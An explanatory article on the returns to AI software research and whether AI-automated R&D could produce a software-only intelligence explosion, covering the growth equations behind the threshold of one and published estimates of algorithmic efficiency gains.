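# Returns to AI software research and the likelihood of a software-only intelligence explosion

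## The question of whether AI software research can feed on itself

The returns to AI software research measure how much AI software improves as people put more work into improving it. Economists and forecasters care about this number because AI systems may soon do most of that work. Better software could then do more research and improve the software further, so progress could speed up without additional chips. Progress could also slow down, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. People in the field call a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, on a fixed stock of computing power, a software intelligence explosion. The question is less remote now that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include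 academics and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What AI software is

Developers can improve an AI system by using more computing power ("compute"), which means buying more or better chips, or by improving its software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define software broadly in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They include basically everything except the hardware: the design of the neural network, the procedure that trains it, the methods for getting good training data, the wording of prompts, and the "scaffolding", which is code around a finished model that lets it use a web browser, for instance. A cleaner set of training examples therefore counts as a software improvement.

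Image-recognition programs let a phone find every picture of a dog. OpenAI measured how much computing power it took to train one to a fixed standard, and found that the requirement fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Faster chips did not contribute to this drop, because OpenAI counted calculations rather than the hours or dollars they cost. The drop reflects a 44-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency, which increases as the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls.

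Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with 1,000 chips and 2019 methods could train a system that would have taken 44,000 of the same chips with 2012 methods. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho explains that better software in effect gives a developer more computing power. The developer can use this gain to cut costs or to build a more capable model. OpenAI mostly cut costs in going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and built a more capable model in going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

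Measurements of efficiency don't capture new abilities. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold a useful conversation and giving it a simple interface, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many doublings of efficiency that was worth. Eth and Davidson suspect that new abilities of this sort have mattered more than doing old things more efficiently. Nearly all the measurements are still of efficiency because that is what people can measure.

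### Training, running and experimenting

An AI company uses its chips for training, inference and experiments. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and the largest runs can take three months or more. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time someone asks it a question. In experiments, researchers test an idea, often on a small model, before risking a full training run on it.

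A gain in one of these need not carry over to the others. In image recognition, though, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a model fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, about the same pace as for training. The distinction matters for a loop in which AI improves AI because running efficiency determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of chips, while training efficiency determines how good a researcher those chips can produce. Most of the available data concern training, so estimates of how fast a population of AI researchers could grow have to use training efficiency as a stand-in for running efficiency. Experiments could also slow the loop, because if a good idea can only be confirmed in a large test, a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same chips.

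### How the loop would work

Suppose a company has trained a system that can do everything its human researchers do at a computer. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can afterwards run many copies. In March 2025 Forethought estimated that the chips needed to train a leading system at the time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues estimated that a single leading developer's computing power in 2026 could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people these companies employ.

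These figures assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current systems do, but it might cost far more. Perhaps the first system able to do the whole job would have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, about as many as the companies already employ. Eth and Davidson raise this possibility and answer that the cost would fall soon afterwards, as costs have so far.

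The copies then go to work on AI software. If they find a way to run the same system on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, or the company can use the freed capacity to run better ones. This stronger workforce then looks for the next improvement. The key question is whether it finds that improvement sooner than the last one, because more researchers are looking but the improvement is also harder to find.

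The returns to software research, usually written *r*, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done on the problem so far) doubles. So *r* is 1 if efficiency also doubles, and 2 if it quadruples. In the simplest model, fully automated research on fixed hardware accelerates when *r* is above 1 and gradually slows when it is below. Nobody observes research effort directly, so estimates of *r* use stand-ins such as the number of staff, published papers, authors or tests run, or a mix of labour and computing power.

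Other obstacles could arise even if *r* is high. Chan and colleagues list limits on data and on computing power for experiments, tasks that turn out to be hard to automate, and steps, such as long training runs, that take time regardless of the number of researchers.

### Why hardware stays out of the calculation

An improved AI system can be used for AI research immediately, while improved chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. A feedback loop that runs only through software could therefore repeat many times before the next data centre is finished, which is the main reason to study it separately.

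Holding the number of chips fixed is a simplification, not a forecast. Companies would keep buying hardware during such a period, which would make an acceleration more likely, so the assumption is cautious in that respect. The fixed-chip case also matters for policy, because many proposals for governing AI track chips or require safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Rapid software progress would undermine both approaches, because models trained below the threshold would keep getting more capable. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also worry that AI could advance a long way before most of the world noticed, if companies concentrated on automating their own research instead of selling to the wider economy.

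### From an argument to an estimate

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the phrase "intelligence explosion" to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make." He assumed the improvements would continue. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named that premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the same issue in 2013 as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This literature did little to test the premise with data.

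Economists had meanwhile been measuring something similar for other reasons. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation in which the pace of discovery depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues applied this approach to data in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that in field after field, from computer chips to crop yields, it had taken more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that the 2020 paper's estimate of returns for the American economy as a whole is about 0.32, and Epoch's own replication gave about 0.25. The loop would die out if AI software behaved like the whole economy, and later studies examine whether software is different.

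Davidson applied this approach to AI in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, hosted a talk on the draft in March 2023. Davidson estimated about a 65% chance of a temporary "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve software faster and faster on roughly fixed hardware. The report also included an early estimate of the returns, about 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research spending. This figure was rough because it combined a deliberately cautious guess at the speed of software progress with an estimate of spending growth that Davidson called "shaky".

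In 2024, Epoch's researchers published statistical estimates for a chess engine and several other kinds of software. The results fell on both sides of 1, and Epoch concluded that they were consistent with a software singularity but not strong evidence for one. Forethought's 2025 report drew heavily on the same estimates, along with evidence on the speed of progress in language models, and concluded more confidently that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. The two groups disagree mostly about what the estimates leave out, above all the computing power that experiments need.

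### The people behind the estimates

Davidson is now a senior research fellow at Forethought and previously worked at Open Philanthropy and the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Forethought. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues lists Eth, the first author of the 2025 report, under the AI Policy Institute. Tom Houlden wrote a follow-up with Davidson in 2025 on how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion would be.

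Ho writes for Epoch's newsletter. Parker Whitfill, Ho's co-author there, listed an MIT affiliation in August 2025 on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written with Cheryl Wu of Yale. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett have left Epoch. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize, whose purpose they describe in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) as building simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs.

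Epoch staff programmed the model behind Davidson's 2023 report, and Davidson's personal website mentions a seat on Epoch's board, so the two are not rival schools. Epoch also has no single position on the question. Much of what its people have written on the subject appeared in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. According to the newsletter's page, these pieces, unlike Epoch's formal reports and papers, give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse.

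Nobody in either group claims to know the answer. Eth and Davidson lean towards an explosion. They think the feedback is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that there are plausible ways around the shortage of computing power and the length of training runs. Erdil and Barnett lean the other way in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which they wrote for Epoch AI before leaving. They would put the odds of a software-only singularity at about even if only researchers' effort mattered, but because experiments matter too, they think it is unlikely, though they can't rule it out. Erdil and Besiroglu sounded firmer on a 2025 podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. According to its description, they find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion is plausible if the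 estimates are taken at face value, but they distrust both the data and the models, and want experiments.

Ho's later essay is tentatively sceptical. Ho expects automated research to speed up AI progress, but guesses that a shortage of computing power will prevent a more extreme acceleration, and puts the chance of software becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year at roughly 15%.

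## Why returns above one would make progress accelerate

Forethought introduces the calculation behind the threshold of 1 with a hypothetical example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough ideas to double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

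Now suppose that the second doubling needs only three papers, and each later one needs 1.5 times as many as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, an infinite series of doublings would finish eight months after the start. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last, since a workforce that has also doubled would finish it in the same time.

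### The law of motion

Economists express the same idea with Charles Jones's 1995 equation. In the form that Epoch AI applies to software, it reads:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises over a period such as a year. *E* is the current amount of research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace but does not affect whether progress speeds up or slows down.

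The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because some of them repeat each other's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

The difficulty parameter, β, describes how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 0, a team of constant size can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 1, the team's percentage growth halves each time efficiency doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

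Diminishing returns can be modelled in other ways, so the choice of this equation needs justifying. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) say in *Estimating Idea Production* that it suits fields where exponential growth in research should eventually lead to exponential growth in efficiency. Forethought adds that a new idea usually improves software by some proportion, such as 10%, and that later ideas take more effort to find. Manufacturing provides indirect support. The costs of transistors and solar panels fell for decades by a regular proportion with each doubling of total production, although production is only loosely related to research. Forethought prefers this equation to the main alternatives, but lists it among the likelier sources of an error that would overturn its whole analysis.

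### Letting AI do the research

While people do the research, *E* depends on budgets and hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it. The research effort is then the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run:

*E* = *c* × *A*

The stock of chips, *c*, is fixed, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *c*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

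Both θ and *c*^λ are constants, so the exponent on *A* determines whether the growth rate changes as efficiency rises. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises. If the two are equal, the exponent is zero and efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Progress therefore accelerates only when *r* = λ/β is above 1. Forethought's two made-up cases have an *r* of about 0.6 and about 1.7.

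Above the threshold, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Modellers claim only that the equation could fit well over a wide range of improvement, and they expect it to stop fitting before that date, much as exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Ord also questions whether a power of *A* is the right form for the feedback.

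### How far above the threshold

In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling after full automation takes four months and β is 0.5, the time between later doublings depends heavily on the exact value of *r*, as the four values below show.

| *r* | Change from one doubling to the next | First five doublings, in months | Ten doublings | Endless doublings |
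|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6% longer | 4, 4.2, 4.5, 4.8, 5.1 | 53 months | never completed |
| 1 | none | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months | never completed |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 4, 3.7, 3.5, 3.2, 3.0 | 30 months | about 60 months |
| 3.6 | 59% shorter | 4, 1.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | under 7 months | under 7 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. They take two and a half years at an *r* of 1.2 and less than seven months at 3.6. Both count as explosions, but for the first year 1.2 looks much more like 0.83, which is a fizzle, than like 3.6. The third doubling arrives after about 11 months at 1.2 and 13 months at 0.83, so somebody watching from inside the company could easily fail to tell which was happening. An estimate that *r* is "above 1" therefore leaves out most of what a forecaster or a government would want to know about timing.

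Even an exact value of *r* would not determine the timing, because the change in time from one doubling to the next depends on the difference between λ and β, while *r* is their ratio. In the last row of the table, where β is 0.5, an *r* of 3.6 requires a λ of 1.8, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress about three and a half times as fast. But Ord and Tadepalli both take λ to be at most 1. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 3.6, β has to be about 0.28, and the endless series of doublings takes about ten months instead of under seven.

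### Measuring *r* before AI takes over

Researchers can estimate *r* from the work people have done so far, because it is a property of the research problem. This makes the equation useful in practice even before the loop is running.

Suppose that research effort and efficiency have both been growing by a steady percentage each year. The left-hand side of Jones's equation is then constant, so *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ on the right must be constant as well. The extra effort has to offset the extra difficulty exactly, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives:

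*r* = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

If research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every eight, *r* is 1.5, because efficiency doubles three times in the two years it takes effort to double twice. The definition of *r* uses cumulative effort, but the result is the same because the running total of an exponentially growing quantity eventually grows at the same rate as the quantity itself.

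The formula is convenient because it doesn't require knowing λ or β. Estimating λ, β and θ separately takes efficiency measurements from at least four points in time, and for many areas of software researchers have only an average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues call the ratio the "naive method" and recommend it for rough estimates. It is exact only when growth is steady. It also works reasonably well when effort keeps rising and λ is fairly large, but it can mislead when λ is small. For a given *r*, a smaller λ means a smaller β, and a field with a small β takes a long time to settle into steady growth. Until it does, the ratio partly reflects how fast efficiency was growing when the data began.

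Another weak point is how effort is measured. For a chess engine, effort could mean the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one, because it starts from a lower base. Faster growth in effort means a lower *r*, so the choice of count alone could move an estimate across the threshold of one.

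### Why human research does not explode

*r* measures what research effort achieves, and the equation does not specify where that effort comes from. People have done nearly all the AI research behind the existing estimates, and more efficient software does not create more human researchers. An *r* above 1 therefore does not imply that progress should already have exploded.

If a laboratory keeps the same number of people, *E* is constant and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^(−β), which falls as *A* rises if β is above 0. With β at 0.5 and a first doubling of four months, the second doubling takes 5.7 months and the third takes eight. These times are the same whether *r* is 0.83 or 3.6. If the laboratory instead doubles its staff every year, efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate, *r* times that of the staff, which could be very fast.

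Under full automation, the research workforce grows exactly as fast as efficiency. If *r* is 1.2, efficiency tends to grow 1.2 times as fast as the workforce. No constant growth rate satisfies both conditions, so both rates keep rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) interpret the historical evidence similarly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In software and AI, as in older industries, past improvements alone have not sped up later ones enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. That would take an additional loop, in which AI contributes to research.

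Humanity may once have been in a loop like this. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over about a million years, the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Ord cites Kremer's model as an earlier case of the same mathematics, in which population and productivity rise together, faster and faster as a definite date approaches.

### The same condition in other notations

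Recent papers use several expressions for the threshold, and one paper uses *r* for a different quantity. The last column of the table gives the value of each expression when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

| Source | Progress accelerates if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Erdil and colleagues | λ/β is above 1 | 1.2 |
| Forethought | efficiency doubles more than once per doubling of cumulative research | 1.2 |
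| Ord | 1 + λ − β is above 1 | 1.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | the total elasticity is above 1 | 1.1 |
| Tadepalli | λη/β is above 1, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough | 1.2 for λη/β if η is 1 |

Ord uses the absolute increase in *A* per year instead of the percentage increase, which adds 1 to the exponent, and calls the whole exponent *r*. An *r* of 1.1 in Ord's paper can therefore describe the same situation as an *r* of 1.2 in Epoch's. An advantage of Ord's exponent is that it includes the gap between λ and β, which determines how quickly doubling times shorten.

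An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues work out how much faster efficiency improves, in absolute terms, when its level is 1% higher, by adding the contributions of every route by which this can happen. The simple model has two routes. Higher efficiency changes the size of the next improvement and the difficulty of finding it, which contributes 1 − β, and it provides more AI researchers, which contributes λ. This approach doesn't require the elasticities to stay constant, so the condition can hold for a while and then fail.

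Tadepalli separates the general level of AI technology from the amount of research that a given set of chips can do. When technology rises by 1%, each chip supplies η% more research. If η is 1, λη/β equals the usual *r*. The distinction matters because, in the substitution *E* = *c* × *A*, *A* must be the efficiency of running AI researchers. Epoch AI cautions that its image recognition data measure training efficiency instead, so the threshold of 1 does not have quite the same meaning for those data.

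Tadepalli's model needs the extra condition in the table because AI never takes over every research task in it. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks too slowly, those tasks hold back progress no matter how efficient the AI researchers become.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that AI does every part of the research. If some tasks still need people, those tasks can hold back the rest. The calculation also assumes that researchers' work is the only input. Epoch AI calls this assumption critical because research also depends on experiments, and if better software does little to reduce the computing power they need, the model overstates the case for an explosion.

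Leaving out the money that AI could earn to pay for more research has the opposite effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback loop, along with feedback between research fields. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Their condition is a broader version of the one above, requiring the combined feedback loops to overcome diminishing returns.

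A constant λ is hard to defend because it implies that a large enough research team could make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues against this with the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because improvements have to be found, then installed, then tested. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. Better ways of dividing and coordinating the work raise this limit.

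If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of research, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an *r* below 1 still rules one out. Past data provide little evidence about this limit if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed time and looking for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

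The difficulty of finding improvements may not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, where the total computation is the sum of what each part needs. If AI improves only one part, the computation it needs shrinks towards zero, and the other part soon accounts for nearly all of the total. Overall progress speeds up and then stalls. Some parts also have a limit on how far they can improve. For example, code that already gets half of a chip's theoretical performance can become at most twice as fast.

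The equation's remaining assumption is that more copies of an AI researcher are as useful as a better one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong for people, it is probably wrong for copies of a mediocre AI system too, and an *r* above 1 would overstate how much progress would accelerate.

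Ord sees an error in the other direction. A model in which the researchers only become cheaper to run describes an "efficiency explosion", but real developers could also use some of their research to make the AI more intelligent. Ord therefore treats the result as something of a lower bound. Forethought tries to cover both kinds of improvement by counting a gain in ability as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. That makes the definition consistent, but Forethought acknowledges that the unit is unclear until AI can do the whole research job.

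## How fast AI software improves

The numerator of *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which researchers usually quote in "times per year". A rate of 3× a year means that developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same performance, so the requirement halves about every seven and a half months. Calculating *r* requires converting these rates to doublings per year. A rate of 3× is about 1.6 doublings and 10× is about 3.3, so replacing an estimate of 3× with one of 10× roughly doubles *r* if the estimate of research effort stays the same.

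Published estimates differ by much more than that. In Tadepalli's simulations of automated research, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

### Two ways to get a rate from released models

The ideal experiment would be to train one model with 2019 methods and another with 2025 methods, on the same large budget, and compare them. That would be very expensive, so nearly all estimates use models that developers have already released. For each model, the researcher needs a release date, a measure of its abilities, and an estimate of the computing power used to train it.

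The simpler method tracks the least computing power anyone has needed to train a model that reaches a fixed score. Suppose the first model to score 60 on some test took 1,000 units of computing power to train. A year later another model gets the same score with 250 units, and a year after that a third does it with 100. The requirement has fallen tenfold in two years, or an average of about 3.2× a year. With real data, researchers plot the computing power used by these record-setting models on a logarithmic scale and fit a line through the points.

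The other method fits a statistical model that predicts performance from computing power and release date, using all the data at once. Suppose that, among models built by the same methods, ten times as much computing power adds 10 points to the score, and that when two models released a year apart use the same computing power, the newer one scores 5 points higher. A year of better software then has the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 3.2 again, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. This result depends heavily on how much computing power improves the score. If a tenfold increase added only 5 points, the same year of software progress would be equivalent to multiplying computing power by 10.

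In the first method, only a handful of models determines each line, so one odd model can change the result a lot. The second uses more of the data, but it gives wrong results if it assumes the wrong relationship between computing power, date and performance.

Researchers have used both methods on image recognition. OpenAI's researchers used the first in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year. The result depends somewhat on the starting point, a 2012 program called AlexNet. If AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 passes through the images, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu later applied the statistical method to the same task and found that the computing power needed halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year. Their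 95% interval ran from 4 to 25 months, so the two results are compatible.

### The historical baseline

The most quoted figure for language models, 3× a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers and their own tests, and 231 of these had enough information to use. The models dated from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

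"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" starts from a known formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text in its training data. To account for better software, it treats a given size and amount of text as worth more each year, at whatever rate best fits the data. It estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

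Ho and colleagues' central estimate held up well when they changed the formula. They tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted held-out data gave a halving time of 7.8 months. The intervals are less stable. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.5× to 64× a year.

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, software became about 22,000 times more efficient. The 2024 paper acknowledges that no comparison between models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Early researchers didn't train language models with huge amounts of computing power, so the later models have no early equivalents to be compared with.

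The estimate also covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem before answering. Post-training was a small part of the work for most of those years, but it has since become a large one.

### Estimates from recent models

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025, measuring performance with an index that averages ten widely used tests. Scher fitted a separate line for each of a series of score levels. Each line that counted towards the average had three to eight record-setting models. The median line gave 16× a year and the weighted average gave 57×. Much of the difference comes from a single line with a slope of almost 30,000× a year, without which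 the weighted average would be about 25×. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that the method was unreliable because its results varied so much and changed with choices that shouldn't matter. Shah also suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high figures. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44× and 16×, and Shah dropped this second objection. By the end, Shah agreed that 3× was too low for what Scher was measuring, and forecast that the computing power needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year.

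Scher measured "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers can match existing capabilities at lower cost. These developers know that the capabilities are possible, may have read how they were achieved, and can train on the leading model's output. A software intelligence explosion depends on progress at the frontier, or how much the best model could improve with fixed computing power. Scher expects catch-up to be faster than frontier progress because a company at the front lacks the advantages of following, but mentions a reason it might not be. If extra computing power does little for the most advanced models, a modest software improvement could be equivalent to an enormous increase in computing power.

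Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, returned to the statistical method with a better measure of performance. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests into a single scale of ability for 179 models, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. To isolate the effect of computing power, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family were trained with the same recipe but different amounts of computing power. Their central estimate of software progress was 6× a year.

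The three families disagree, however. The first Llama models imply 5× a year, Llama 2 implies 4×, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×, with intervals that together run from 1× to 50×. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also analysed the data in several other ways:

- With one slope for all models, whatever their training methods, they got 2.7× a year. They expect this to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more computing power and better software, so computing power gets credit for some of the software.
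- A regression on computing power and date together gave 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×.
- Tracking the least computing power at ten levels of ability gave a median of about 10×, and individual results from 2× to 400×.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much effective compute must have grown to explain the growth in time horizon, then removed the growth in physical computing power. This left software progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. Unlike the 2024 baseline, this estimate includes post-training. But it depends on how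 time horizon rises with computing power in just two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and Llama 3.1 gave the suspicious result above.

In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed all of these and gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The evidence that progress is at least several-fold a year seems stronger than the evidence for any particular number. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge despite using the same amount of training compute, which implies 2× to 5× a year. However, progress of 10× a year would mean that methods became about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are, and suspects that better data and larger training runs explain much of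 the gain.

| Source | Data | Method | Times per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | image recognition, 2012–2019 | least compute at a fixed score | 1.7 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image recognition | statistical model | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | statistical model | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Scher | language models, 2023–2025 | least compute at a fixed score | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |
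| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | ability scale from 38 tests | statistical model | 6 | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | statistical model | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho, 2026 | the estimates for language models | judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Other estimates fall in a similar range. The forecaster Eli Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is about 6.3× a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares Amodei's figure with the 2024 baseline and a 3× estimate for the cost of running models, and notes how close the three are. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the baseline covers pre-training over a decade, the 3× estimate covers running models over about 19 months, and Amodei's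 figure is an executive's guess.

### Retraining an old model

Retraining an old model with new methods avoids some of these statistical problems. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700. He estimated that the original cost $100,000 to train in 2019, according to Jaime Sevilla of Epoch on the AXRP podcast (*Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, 2024). By that estimate, the cost fell about 140-fold in five years, or 2.7× a year. Some of the fall came from cheaper chips, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-2 cost to train.

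In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on the same eight chips. *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific research, reports that the record time fell from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, a 28-fold improvement. The Aster system accounted for the last 1.6 seconds of that reduction, mostly by improving how the program moves data in and out of memory. Counting calculations would miss much of that gain, so speed on real chips is not quite the same as algorithmic efficiency. The competition also doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a model thousands of times larger.

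### Problems with the measurements

The leading companies rarely say how much computing power they used, so many of the most important models are missing from the data or appear with rough estimates. This can change which models set records. Scher cites OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level of performance first and may have used less computing power. With a good estimate for o1, Grok 3 might not have counted as a record, and that line would have been less steep. Shah thinks missing models more often make progress look slower than it is.

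Another problem is that most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a year or two, so few can compare models over a long period. The combined scale in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues avoids this problem, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Anthropic's models, for instance, do better on a programming test than the scale predicts and worse on a test with images.

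Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make scores rise faster than real ability and the estimates too high. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had published results with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models did slightly better on the first group, by about two or three months' worth of progress, but the difference could easily have been chance. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check wouldn't detect a developer who trained on the style of question that benchmarks use, since that would raise scores in both groups.

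Post-training is harder to account for because there is little public information on how much computing power it uses. An analysis by Ho and a colleague suggests that the first reasoning models brought a one-time efficiency gain of roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. But these models write out long reasoning before they answer, so they use more computing power each time they run. Shah told Scher that training compute is therefore no longer a good proxy for the total cost of an ability, as it was before reasoning models.

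Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, also makes progress look fast. A small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its "teacher", BERT, with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their main analysis, and putting them back changed the result only from 6× to about 5×. However, companies often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained. Distillation can make the abilities of a company's best model much cheaper to run, but it can't produce a better model than that.

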